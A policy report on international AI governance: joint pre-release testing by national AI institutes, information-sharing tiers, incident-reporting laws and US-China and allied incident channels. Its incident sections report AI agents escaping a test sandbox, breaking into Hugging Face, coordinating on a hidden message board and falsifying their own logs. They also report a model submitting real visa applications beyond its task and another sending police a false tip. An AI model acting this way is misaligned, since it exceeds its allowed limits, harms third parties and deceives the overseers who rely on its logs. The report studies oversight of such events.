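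Model A, the larger of the two, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B passed between 14% and 35%. A model also failed a task if it refused an innocent request or could not complete it, so these rates measure more than safety. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. With only 156 tasks, one model's pass rate in one language has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

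The exercise was more informative about marking. Two other models marked the same work as the human testers, and their marks differed from the testers' on about 23% and 28% of tasks. The models were more lenient than the testers in most languages. An institute that relied on automatic marking could therefore tell its partners that an agent was safer than it was.

The cybersecurity results need similar caution. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so a low score might reflect a broken test as well as a weak model.

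The institutes pooled methods and some results, but the published report does not name the two models, so nobody can use it to choose a product or warn users. The members learned testing methods without sharing any developer's unreleased model, which may explain why ten governments could agree to take part. The United States contributed to the first two exercises but is not listed as a participant in the third.

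### Britain and the United States

The British and American institutes have shared more sensitive work with each other. In April 2024 their governments signed a memorandum that lets them exchange researchers and information, as Hemmadi (2024) reports in *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests*. That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes them describing the tests as "separate but complementary".

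The 2025 work followed a similar pattern. In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI said it had completed its research on the two companies' systems in partnership with the British institute. But in OpenAI's account, CAISI focused on the security of the agent and the British testers on biology. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked it after release, so this was only partly a joint pre-release test.

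Separate tests benefit the developer because two institutes that already have access to an unreleased model can share results while revealing little that the recipient could not have found itself. An institute without access would learn something new about the product from the same results.

The arrangement also depends on both governments allowing it. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official explained the policy with the words "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*) and said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, the second time in a month that it had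 not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The US government reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which could take up much of the time available to test a model before release. Nothing in the official's explanation suggests that the British institute had leaked a result or offended a developer, so better confidentiality rules would not have prevented the interruption.

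Britain has other partners, but they cannot easily replace the United States. On 13 October it renewed its AI security partnership with Canada. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries promise to exchange information regularly on model capabilities and testing methods, and to explore coordinated tests. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Canada's institute has its own agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere. But Canada would still need someone else to have access to the strongest American models and permission to share the results.

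### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr wrote her 2025 framework for the British and American institutes, which have information that other members of the network lack. If a piece of information seems useful to share, the institute would check whether it includes sensitive proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security. The answers determine which of three tiers the information belongs to.

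| Answers | Tier and default | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No to both | "No Brainers": share with the whole network | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| At least one unclear, and neither a yes | "Gray Area": decide case by case | Test results shared after release, detailed testing methods, forecasts of what future models will be able to do |
| Yes to either | "High Trust": keep from the network, but perhaps share with a chosen ally | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

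A test result moves from the third tier to the second when the developer releases the model, because competitors can then examine it themselves.

Thurnherr prefers pairs for the third tier because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute independently has a 2% chance of leaking a result. Sending the result to one ally adds a 2% risk, while sending it to nine members adds a risk of 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17%. The true risk surely varies between institutes, which strengthens the case for pairs because an institute can choose the ally it trusts most, while a message to the whole network also reaches the least secure member.

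Her other reason is that wider sharing could cost an institute the developers' trust.

The tiers are less clear-cut in practice than in the table. Thurnherr puts detailed testing methods in the middle tier, but she also warns that leaking them could help someone draw dangerous abilities out of a model. The answer to her second question therefore seems to be yes for a biological weapons test, which would move that method to the third tier, though it would be no for an arithmetic test. She accepts that future work should divide the categories more finely. Until then, an institute should classify each document individually, whatever its category.

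### Countries without a frontier developer

Kenya, a network member, wrote ten fraud tasks for the third joint exercise and helped with the translation. Under Thurnherr's tiers, it might still learn nothing about a dangerous American model until the model was already available to Kenyans. Most other members would be in a similar position unless Britain or the United States chose them as allies.

Kenyans can benefit from the tests without their government seeing the results if the developer can fix the flaws. When OpenAI repairs a safeguard in ChatGPT, the repair can protect users in Nairobi as well as in London, even if the Kenyan government does not know how the attack worked. Sharing results matters much more when the danger comes from what the model can do. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, every country needs time to protect its hospitals and power stations.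 The White House used this argument for testing models before its partners did, and it applies equally to Kenya.

An institute could meet part of this need with a short warning that describes the danger but omits the model's name, its scores and the testing method. Thurnherr already allows for less detailed versions of cyber incident reports. Recipients might guess which developer was involved, but a warning to fix a certain kind of software would reveal far less than the full test result.

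Others would change who holds the information. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the network grow into an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Membership could give countries access to advanced AI chips, which would be a reason to join. Such a hub could treat its members more equally, but it would need the support of the United States, whose export controls restrict those chips. A government that objects to testing by Britain is also unlikely to accept testing by an agency with a much wider membership.

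BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports calls for countries such as Canada to act together. A coalition could pay for more testers and share their findings on models already on the market, but it could not test an unreleased American model without the developer's consent.

### Relying on goodwill

Thurnherr's caution about upsetting developers follows from the institutes' lack of legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute would need new legislation to force developers to give it access.

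Such a law would help against a reluctant company, but it would not have settled the dispute of September 2026. If Britain had demanded a model and the United States had asked the developer to withhold it, the developer would probably have refused the British demand. Thurnherr's framework protects the relationship between institutes and companies, but the threat in this case came from the developers' own government.

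Supporters of voluntary testing can also argue that companies do more for testers out of goodwill than they would under a legal order. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for the British testers and met them almost every week. A company forced to cooperate might hand over only the model. This is a good reason to keep voluntary cooperation, but a legal minimum would still be useful if a company stops cooperating.

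Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to depend less on early access by helping to build a domestic testing industry and by leading research on new threats. It can also test released models and open-weight models without a special agreement. This work would preserve its expertise during a dispute, although it would learn about the most capable models later than it does now.

### Tests that sharing can spoil

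A developer can spoil a test by training a model on its questions, even by accident if the training data includes web pages that contain them. Testers call this contamination, and the network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian institute's parent ministry, suggests publishing part of a test and keeping the rest private as a check. Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 published questions correctly but only 60% of 200 unpublished questions of the same difficulty. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so the model has probably seen the published questions. The post adds that testers need to withhold a large proportion of the questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar questions for training.

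Methods for getting past safeguards are more dangerous to share than ordinary test questions, but developers need the details to fix the flaw. ISED therefore recommends different levels of disclosure. The public would get a general description of the test, its results and its limits. Developers and trusted governments, including members of the network, might get the full attack.

This gives the network more information than Thurnherr's case-by-case approach does. It would also suit Canada, which depends on others for information about the strongest American models. But Thurnherr's approach seems safer while an attack still works. An institute that cannot test an unreleased model has little use for the full attack on it, and a description would be enough for its staff to know what to look for later.

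Keeping tests private makes results harder to compare. If the British and Japanese institutes use different secret questions, scores of 70% in London and 60% in Tokyo may differ only because Tokyo's test was harder. The institutes could agree on the subject, difficulty and marking rules while writing their own questions, or one could run its test for the other and return only the score. Encrypted or enclosed testing might eventually allow closer comparisons.

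The developer may also see the questions. When an institute tests a model on the developer's servers, it sends its questions there, and the developer could record them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the outside testing of companies' models, argues that both sides need privacy and that current methods protect the testers particularly poorly. An agreement could forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but the institute would have difficulty checking that it complied.

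## AI incident reports to national authorities and public databases

Developers choose whether to let an AI institute test an unreleased model, but EU and Californian law requires them to report some of the incidents their models cause. These laws did little to reveal the best-known AI breakout of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim told the public first, and California's officials concluded that OpenAI had not been required to report the incident to them. The US government now demands reports of such events, but no law clearly authorizes it to do so. Authorities mostly do not share the reports they receive.

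### The duties to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a Code of Practice that developers can sign does. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the Code requires a developer to report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must include the root cause.

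California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "critical safety incidents". These include deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Some dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model also counts, but only if it occurs outside an evaluation.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
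|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Death, injury, a breach of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office |
| California | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or certain deceptive behaviour | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
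| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
| US federal government | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a process still under design |
| China | Unlawful content and misuse of AI services | Promptly | The internet regulator and other authorities |

China's reporting requirements date from 2023 and mainly concern the content that AI services publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that the requirements do not directly address catastrophic events but give the government a channel for reports. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it also had round-the-clock contacts at government agencies for dangers such as biological misuse and cyberattacks.

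A Californian report contains much less than a European one. According to Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, the state's form must cover the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The form need not cover the cause, so another developer could learn little from a completed report.

California exempts the reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list does not include foreign governments, so a report about a model that Canadians use could reach the Canadian government from California only if the US federal government passed it on. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual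 summary without names. Because there are so few large developers and the reporting threshold is so high, the summary may contain no incidents, or readers may easily work out which developers were involved.

The EU has more freedom to share. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission may, but does not have to, exchange such information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

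### The federal demand

On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders as saying the process "is not optional". The statement did not specify what would happen to a company that did not report an incident, who else could see a report, or whether allied governments would receive one. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the developers, which is weaker than a law. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

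A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a way for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The next day, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's central term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An event can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed, but not if an attacker's hidden instruction is the primary cause.

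The guidance also defines near misses and gives companies channels for reporting them to the three agencies. It asks companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This is close to what an accident investigator would want. But the guidance is voluntary, and the binding Californian law excludes most of the events the guidance describes.

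### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in the summer of 2026 of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company switched off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

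Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds details from an investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. Around 1,200 agents found a hidden message board where they could leave notes for each other, and 700 joined the attack. Some falsified parts of their own activity logs.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without help. Its account, published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test days after Hugging Face had shut it down, and then disclosed its part. A stricter deadline would not have produced an earlier report, because the deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, and Hugging Face discovered this one before OpenAI did.

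OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but California was not entitled to a formal report. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The agents had injured nobody and had caused far less than $1 billion in damage. They had falsified logs, which resembles the deceptive behaviour that the law mentions, but they did so during a test, and KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Snow's reading therefore seems sound, so it would be up to legislators rather than officials to close the gap. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

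The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to widen the law to cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. This addition would fit the Hugging Face breach well, but it would miss an agent that caused trouble through a public website without breaking into anything.

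OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, although Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to, because the breach arguably did none of the kinds of harm in the law's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's notice insufficient and began looking into the breach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

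Other developers could read OpenAI's technical report and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. They also covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Other developers could therefore learn much about what the agents did, but not why the test continued despite the earlier signs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may have heard more in private.

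The breach was unusual because its victim had the skill to detect it and a reason to publish. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Google disclosed its part in the Irregular case only when a newspaper asked for comment. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A named government contact for foreign developers would have given OpenAI a better place to send its report, but would not have solved the larger problem of the month's delay.

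### Twenty visa applications

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

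Anthropic found these incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and told the White House task force the next day. Anthropic published a report that evening that confirmed several incidents but did not go into detail about the other government agencies involved. In July, one of its models had also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. The police learned in early October where the tip had come from and criticised the delay.

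The visa applications are the best recent example of self-reporting, because Anthropic disclosed them when nobody else had publicly traced them to the company. The model had not broken into a computer or injured anyone, so SB 53 almost certainly did not apply. The applications do appear to fit the federal definition of a control incident, and Hoefer uses them to illustrate it.

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. More than four months passed between the first application and its discovery, and at most about two weeks between the discovery and the call to the State Department. New York's 72-hour limit, if it applied, would have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, a regulator would have to require developers to check their agents' logs regularly for actions outside the test.

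In response, the government's task force called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent" and warned that it would not tolerate late notice. The complaint about lateness was fair, especially since the police could have wasted time on a false lead in a murder case. But the statement offered no leniency to companies that report themselves. An executive at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to search old logs for incidents, since reporting one would bring a public rebuke.

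### What GovAI would change

GovAI concluded in September that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent parties investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. It made seven recommendations, which the table applies to the events of 2026.

| Recommendation | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the irregular activity it detected in May |
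| Cover training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face breach would no longer fall outside the rules because it began in a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigators could have examined OpenAI's safeguards and response |
| Improve the means of tracing an agent to its operator | Hugging Face could have found out sooner whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Logs of an event in May would still exist when somebody looked for it in September |
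| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Anthropic would have known what protection it gained by coming forward |
| Require repair plans, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers would have received the lessons without depending on what OpenAI chose to publish |

Extending incident reporting to tests and internal use would make the biggest difference, because many of the 2026 incidents began there. It would also be the easiest change to write into law, since legislators would mainly have to remove an exclusion. Independent investigation is harder to set up because somebody has to employ the investigators and give them access to a company's systems, and a state emergency office probably has neither the staff nor the expertise.

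Critics of broad reporting duties worry that they would bring in more reports than the recipient can handle. For example, a careless definition of an incident could count the Hugging Face breach as 700 incidents, one for each agent that joined the attack, and even the visa forms as 20. Regulators could avoid much of this by asking for one report per cause. An AI authority could also be selective, as NASA is with pilots' reports, by taking a short notice of every near miss and asking for a full account of only a few.

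The effect on candour is harder to fix. Hoefer points out that a good report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need this information to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to prove negligence. A safe harbour from regulators, like the FAA's waiver, would not stop private lawsuits. California exempts reports from public records requests, but that does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its copy.

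This concern is a reason to limit how courts and regulators may use the reports, not to leave out near misses. Companies that fear lawsuits already write less down, whatever the reporting rules require. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself but still let them obtain the underlying logs and question the engineers. Companies would still face claims for the harm they caused, but reporting early would not strengthen those claims.

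### The database that waited for partners

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms that AI systems have caused. Sean McGregor began work on it in late 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and had no shared record of them. He planned the catalogue as one part of a federated system of company and government collections. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that after eight years this system "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

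McGregor attributes the companies' absence to liability. A plaintiff must prove harm to win damages, and an incident record documents harm, so a company that keeps careful records may be creating evidence against itself. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything an incident.

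Governments have avoided cataloguing AI harms for a related reason. Such a catalogue could help people sue powerful companies, and those companies would resist it. Governments have long collected data on software vulnerabilities, however, and most companies accept this as useful to everyone. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and widen the collection later. This is politically shrewd, but it would at first exclude cases like the visa applications, which involved no hacking.

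His advice to companies fits the original plan less well. He suggests that in-house lawyers turn incident records into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make the company's own products safer, but competitors would see neither the records nor the requirements.

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their failures within months of McGregor's note, so liability cannot be the whole explanation. But they had strong reasons to publish, because Hugging Face had already made a public disclosure and the State Department was bound to ask questions. Fear of lawsuits probably matters more for incidents that nobody else is about to reveal, which are the ones a shared database needs.

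Without data from companies, the catalogue depends largely on the press. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) estimated that public databases contained a small fraction of all incidents. It proposed a voluntary national hub, probably at NIST, costing $10 million to $25 million a year. Contributors who let others see a redacted version of their reports would get fuller access to everyone else's. The AI Incident Database cannot offer companies this exchange because anyone can already read it. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and start with voluntary reporting.

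### Flaw reports that stop at the first recipient

Researchers and users who find flaws have several places to report them, but companies have few reasons to pass those reports on. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that eight coordinated with other organisations in some form, nine allowed public disclosure, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The coordination rarely seems to include competitors, though the survey did not count how many reports developers pass on.

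Developers would also struggle to forward their reports automatically, because there seems to be no machine-readable standard for them. The forms range from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53 on MITRE's. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and where the user was. For example, a flaw in Claude might appear on Anthropic's website but not in another company's product that uses the same model. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text, so a person has to read each report to determine whether it concerns one of the recipient's products.

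FLARE-AI, the researchers' own tool, produces reports in a structured, machine-readable format and suggests recipients based on the details the reporter enters. International standards bodies are also working on formats. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators such as the AI Office, though some recipients may forward them to regulators. A researcher could therefore use one form to warn several developers but still have to write to the authorities separately.

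### Inboxes more than hubs

The official recipients store reports centrally, as a hub would, but share little with the companies that submit them. California will return an annual summary at most. The federal guidance comes closer to a hub design because it creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses, but the rules for what the agencies redistribute are unsettled.

The few links between authorities, from the EU to foreign regulators and from California to the federal government, are optional. California may also accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own, and that standard need not require a report to the state. If the task force's process became such a standard, developers could report to the federal government instead of California, leaving the state with less information than it gets now.

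In practice, the developer is the link between authorities, because only it knows which ones it has told about an incident. OpenAI could compare what it told EU officials with what it told American officials, but neither side could do so without asking the other or OpenAI. A developer could therefore give each authority a slightly different account, or report only to the one that can fine it.

Many countries have no AI incident reporting system for a hub or peer-to-peer network to connect. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's systems in one of the other countries, the developer might have nobody to notify except the hospital.

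## Channels between governments for AI incidents

Governments have few agreed ways to tell each other when an AI system from one country causes trouble in another. The channels in use or under discussion range from a direct line between two rival governments to a United Nations (UN) body. In autumn 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel, and American officials briefed Britain on newly found weaknesses in encryption. Singapore, France and others proposed arrangements with more members, which are still at an early stage.

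### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that it would cover AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent presented it as a communication channel, not a treaty, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China wants to reopen that issue most.

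Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit five days later with two agreements on AI. They set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, which will next meet in November, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both agreements from the Chinese side. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House wrote of "SI incidents" and the Chinese government of "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the difference should not affect what the channel covers.

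The governments left most practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the notifications would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. An incident involving a military AI system could therefore belong to either channel, or to neither.

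Neither government can enforce the agreement or check what the other reports. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore compares the agreement with Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps that rivals took to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The channel would be worth having if it prevented one dangerous misunderstanding, even though it will not slow AI development in either country.

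### Why rivals may want a line for two

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a bilateral channel because the United States and China build most of the leading models and because two parties can reach agreement more easily than twenty. Karson and Koh, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published this provisional advice after Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

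A two-party line also limits embarrassment. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally damaged an American hospital's records, Beijing might admit it to Washington but not to a hub whose members included India and Japan. The two rivals also don't need to find a central operator they both trust, which would be hard because each would suspect any host close to the other. And a government that contributes nothing can go unnoticed in a large exchange, but when there are only two parties, the other will soon notice and may stop sharing too.

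Karson and Koh's main political worry is that China might demand concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel at risk, and there is some evidence that they do. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. According to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Bessent said China was alarmed when Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The emergency plan is better evidence, because Bessent was describing China's thinking while promoting his own proposal.

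The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defence ministries, but neither suits an AI emergency. Karson and Koh report that calls on the hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice. An AI agent can do a great deal in that time, and the officials who answer might not understand what it has done.

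The table sets Karson and Koh's main recommendations against what was publicly known about the channel in November.

| Recommendation | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two parties only | Agreed |
| Voluntary, for communication only | Consistent with how Bessent presented it |
| Civilian hosts: the US State Department with CAISI, and China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator | No host named; the first AI talks took place within the trade negotiations |
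| Shared risks only, such as accidents, theft of models and misuse by criminals; no attacks by either state | Uncontrolled agents and misuse by non-state groups discussed; no published threshold |
| Regular use outside emergencies | A periodic dialogue, but no announced routine for the channel itself |

Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because governments tend to break off military contacts during political disputes. China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. But disputes can also interrupt civilian contacts. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks on AI took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. If the same officials ran the incident channel, a dispute over tariffs could close it. The two leaders extended the trade truce,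 which was due to end on 10 November, by only two months, so such a dispute could come as early as January.

Regular use of the line matters because real alerts may be rare. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face breach would probably not have met that definition, and the visa applications certainly would not. Officials who had never used the line might not know whom to call, or might mistake the first message for a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also calls for regular communication. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggested to EconoTimes that the two sides begin by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. For example, they could exchange advice on attacks that are already public, which would give staff a reason to speak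 every month.

### Silence, suspicion and companies that do not tell

The usual model for a channel between governments on AI incidents is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. Each side staffs its end around the clock and sends short messages in a fixed format, mostly notices that arms control treaties require. The State Department hosts the American end, so it already has experience running such a channel.

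Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that a government knows when it has tested a missile, but most advanced AI belongs to companies, and a government may know only what they choose to report. OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own test. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Washington could not have warned Beijing in time, however good the channel between them was.

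A channel can make such a delay more dangerous, because the other side may treat silence as evidence of an attack. Suppose engineers in China find an American AI agent in a power company's network. Before hearing from Washington, officials in Beijing think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. They assume that an attacker would, one time in five, falsely report an accident. If *a* is the share of real accidents that Washington warns about, the chance of an attack is 0.2/(0.2 + *a*) after a warning and 0.8/(1.8 − *a*) after silence.

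| Share of accidents that Washington warns about | Chance of an attack after a warning | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 100% |
| Half | 29% | 62% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If Washington usually warns Beijing of accidents, a warning reassures Beijing more, but silence also alarms it more. The worst case is that Beijing wrongly believes Washington knows about every accident. Chinese officials would then treat an accident that an American company had not yet noticed as an attack. Al-Sayed notes that the United States has itself suggested it might answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, so the consequences of such an error could be enormous.

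Al-Sayed concludes that a channel of this kind is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. Karson and Koh agree that both countries need better reporting at home, but they would start the channel now because regulation may take too long. Their case is stronger, because a government can already share the incidents it knows about and a channel costs little. But each government should tell the other how much it can see, including what its companies have to report and how quickly. It could also send an early message saying only that it is looking into an event, which would give it time to investigate without admitting fault.

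A government may also keep quiet about an incident it knows of, because a warning can reveal a weakness in its systems or what its models can do. In some cases it would also have to reveal a suspicion to the country it suspects. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Asking Beijing about the cargo might have helped to expose the error, but if the intelligence had been right, it would have alerted the people moving the parts. Checks within the military protect against this kind of mistake better than any channel to China.

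### How the encryption warning travelled

Allies have less reason to suspect each other's warnings, but they still depend on whichever government hears first to pass the warning on. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the US government before telling the public. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. American officials also briefed Britain. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

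The companies made their announcement on 5 December. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, but said that the newer American standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They also brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

The information therefore went from two companies to their own government, then to a close ally, and finally to everyone else in a much reduced form. Other allies may have had private briefings. Most governments probably had none, so they learned what to do but not what was wrong. Because the newer standards are public, Kenya or Brazil can adopt them as freely as Britain can. But the announcement gives little help to a country that cannot replace all its encryption at once and needs to know which systems to replace first.

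Saying so little was reasonable, because naming an algorithm would have told attackers where to look. But the vagueness also caused problems. Bitcoin fell sharply, and people had to guess which systems were in danger until the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. A short list of widely used systems that were unaffected might have reduced some of the alarm without identifying the vulnerable ones, although a long enough list would reveal them by elimination.

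This route gives the first government a lot of power. The National Security Agency protects American networks but also collects foreign intelligence, and a weakness in other countries' encryption could help it do the latter. Nothing public suggests that the agency tried to delay the announcement. But no agreement entitled other countries to a warning by a certain date, so they depended on the goodwill of the companies and of Washington. Secrecy is also a poor long-term plan, because two companies found such weaknesses separately and another developer, perhaps a Chinese one, could do the same.

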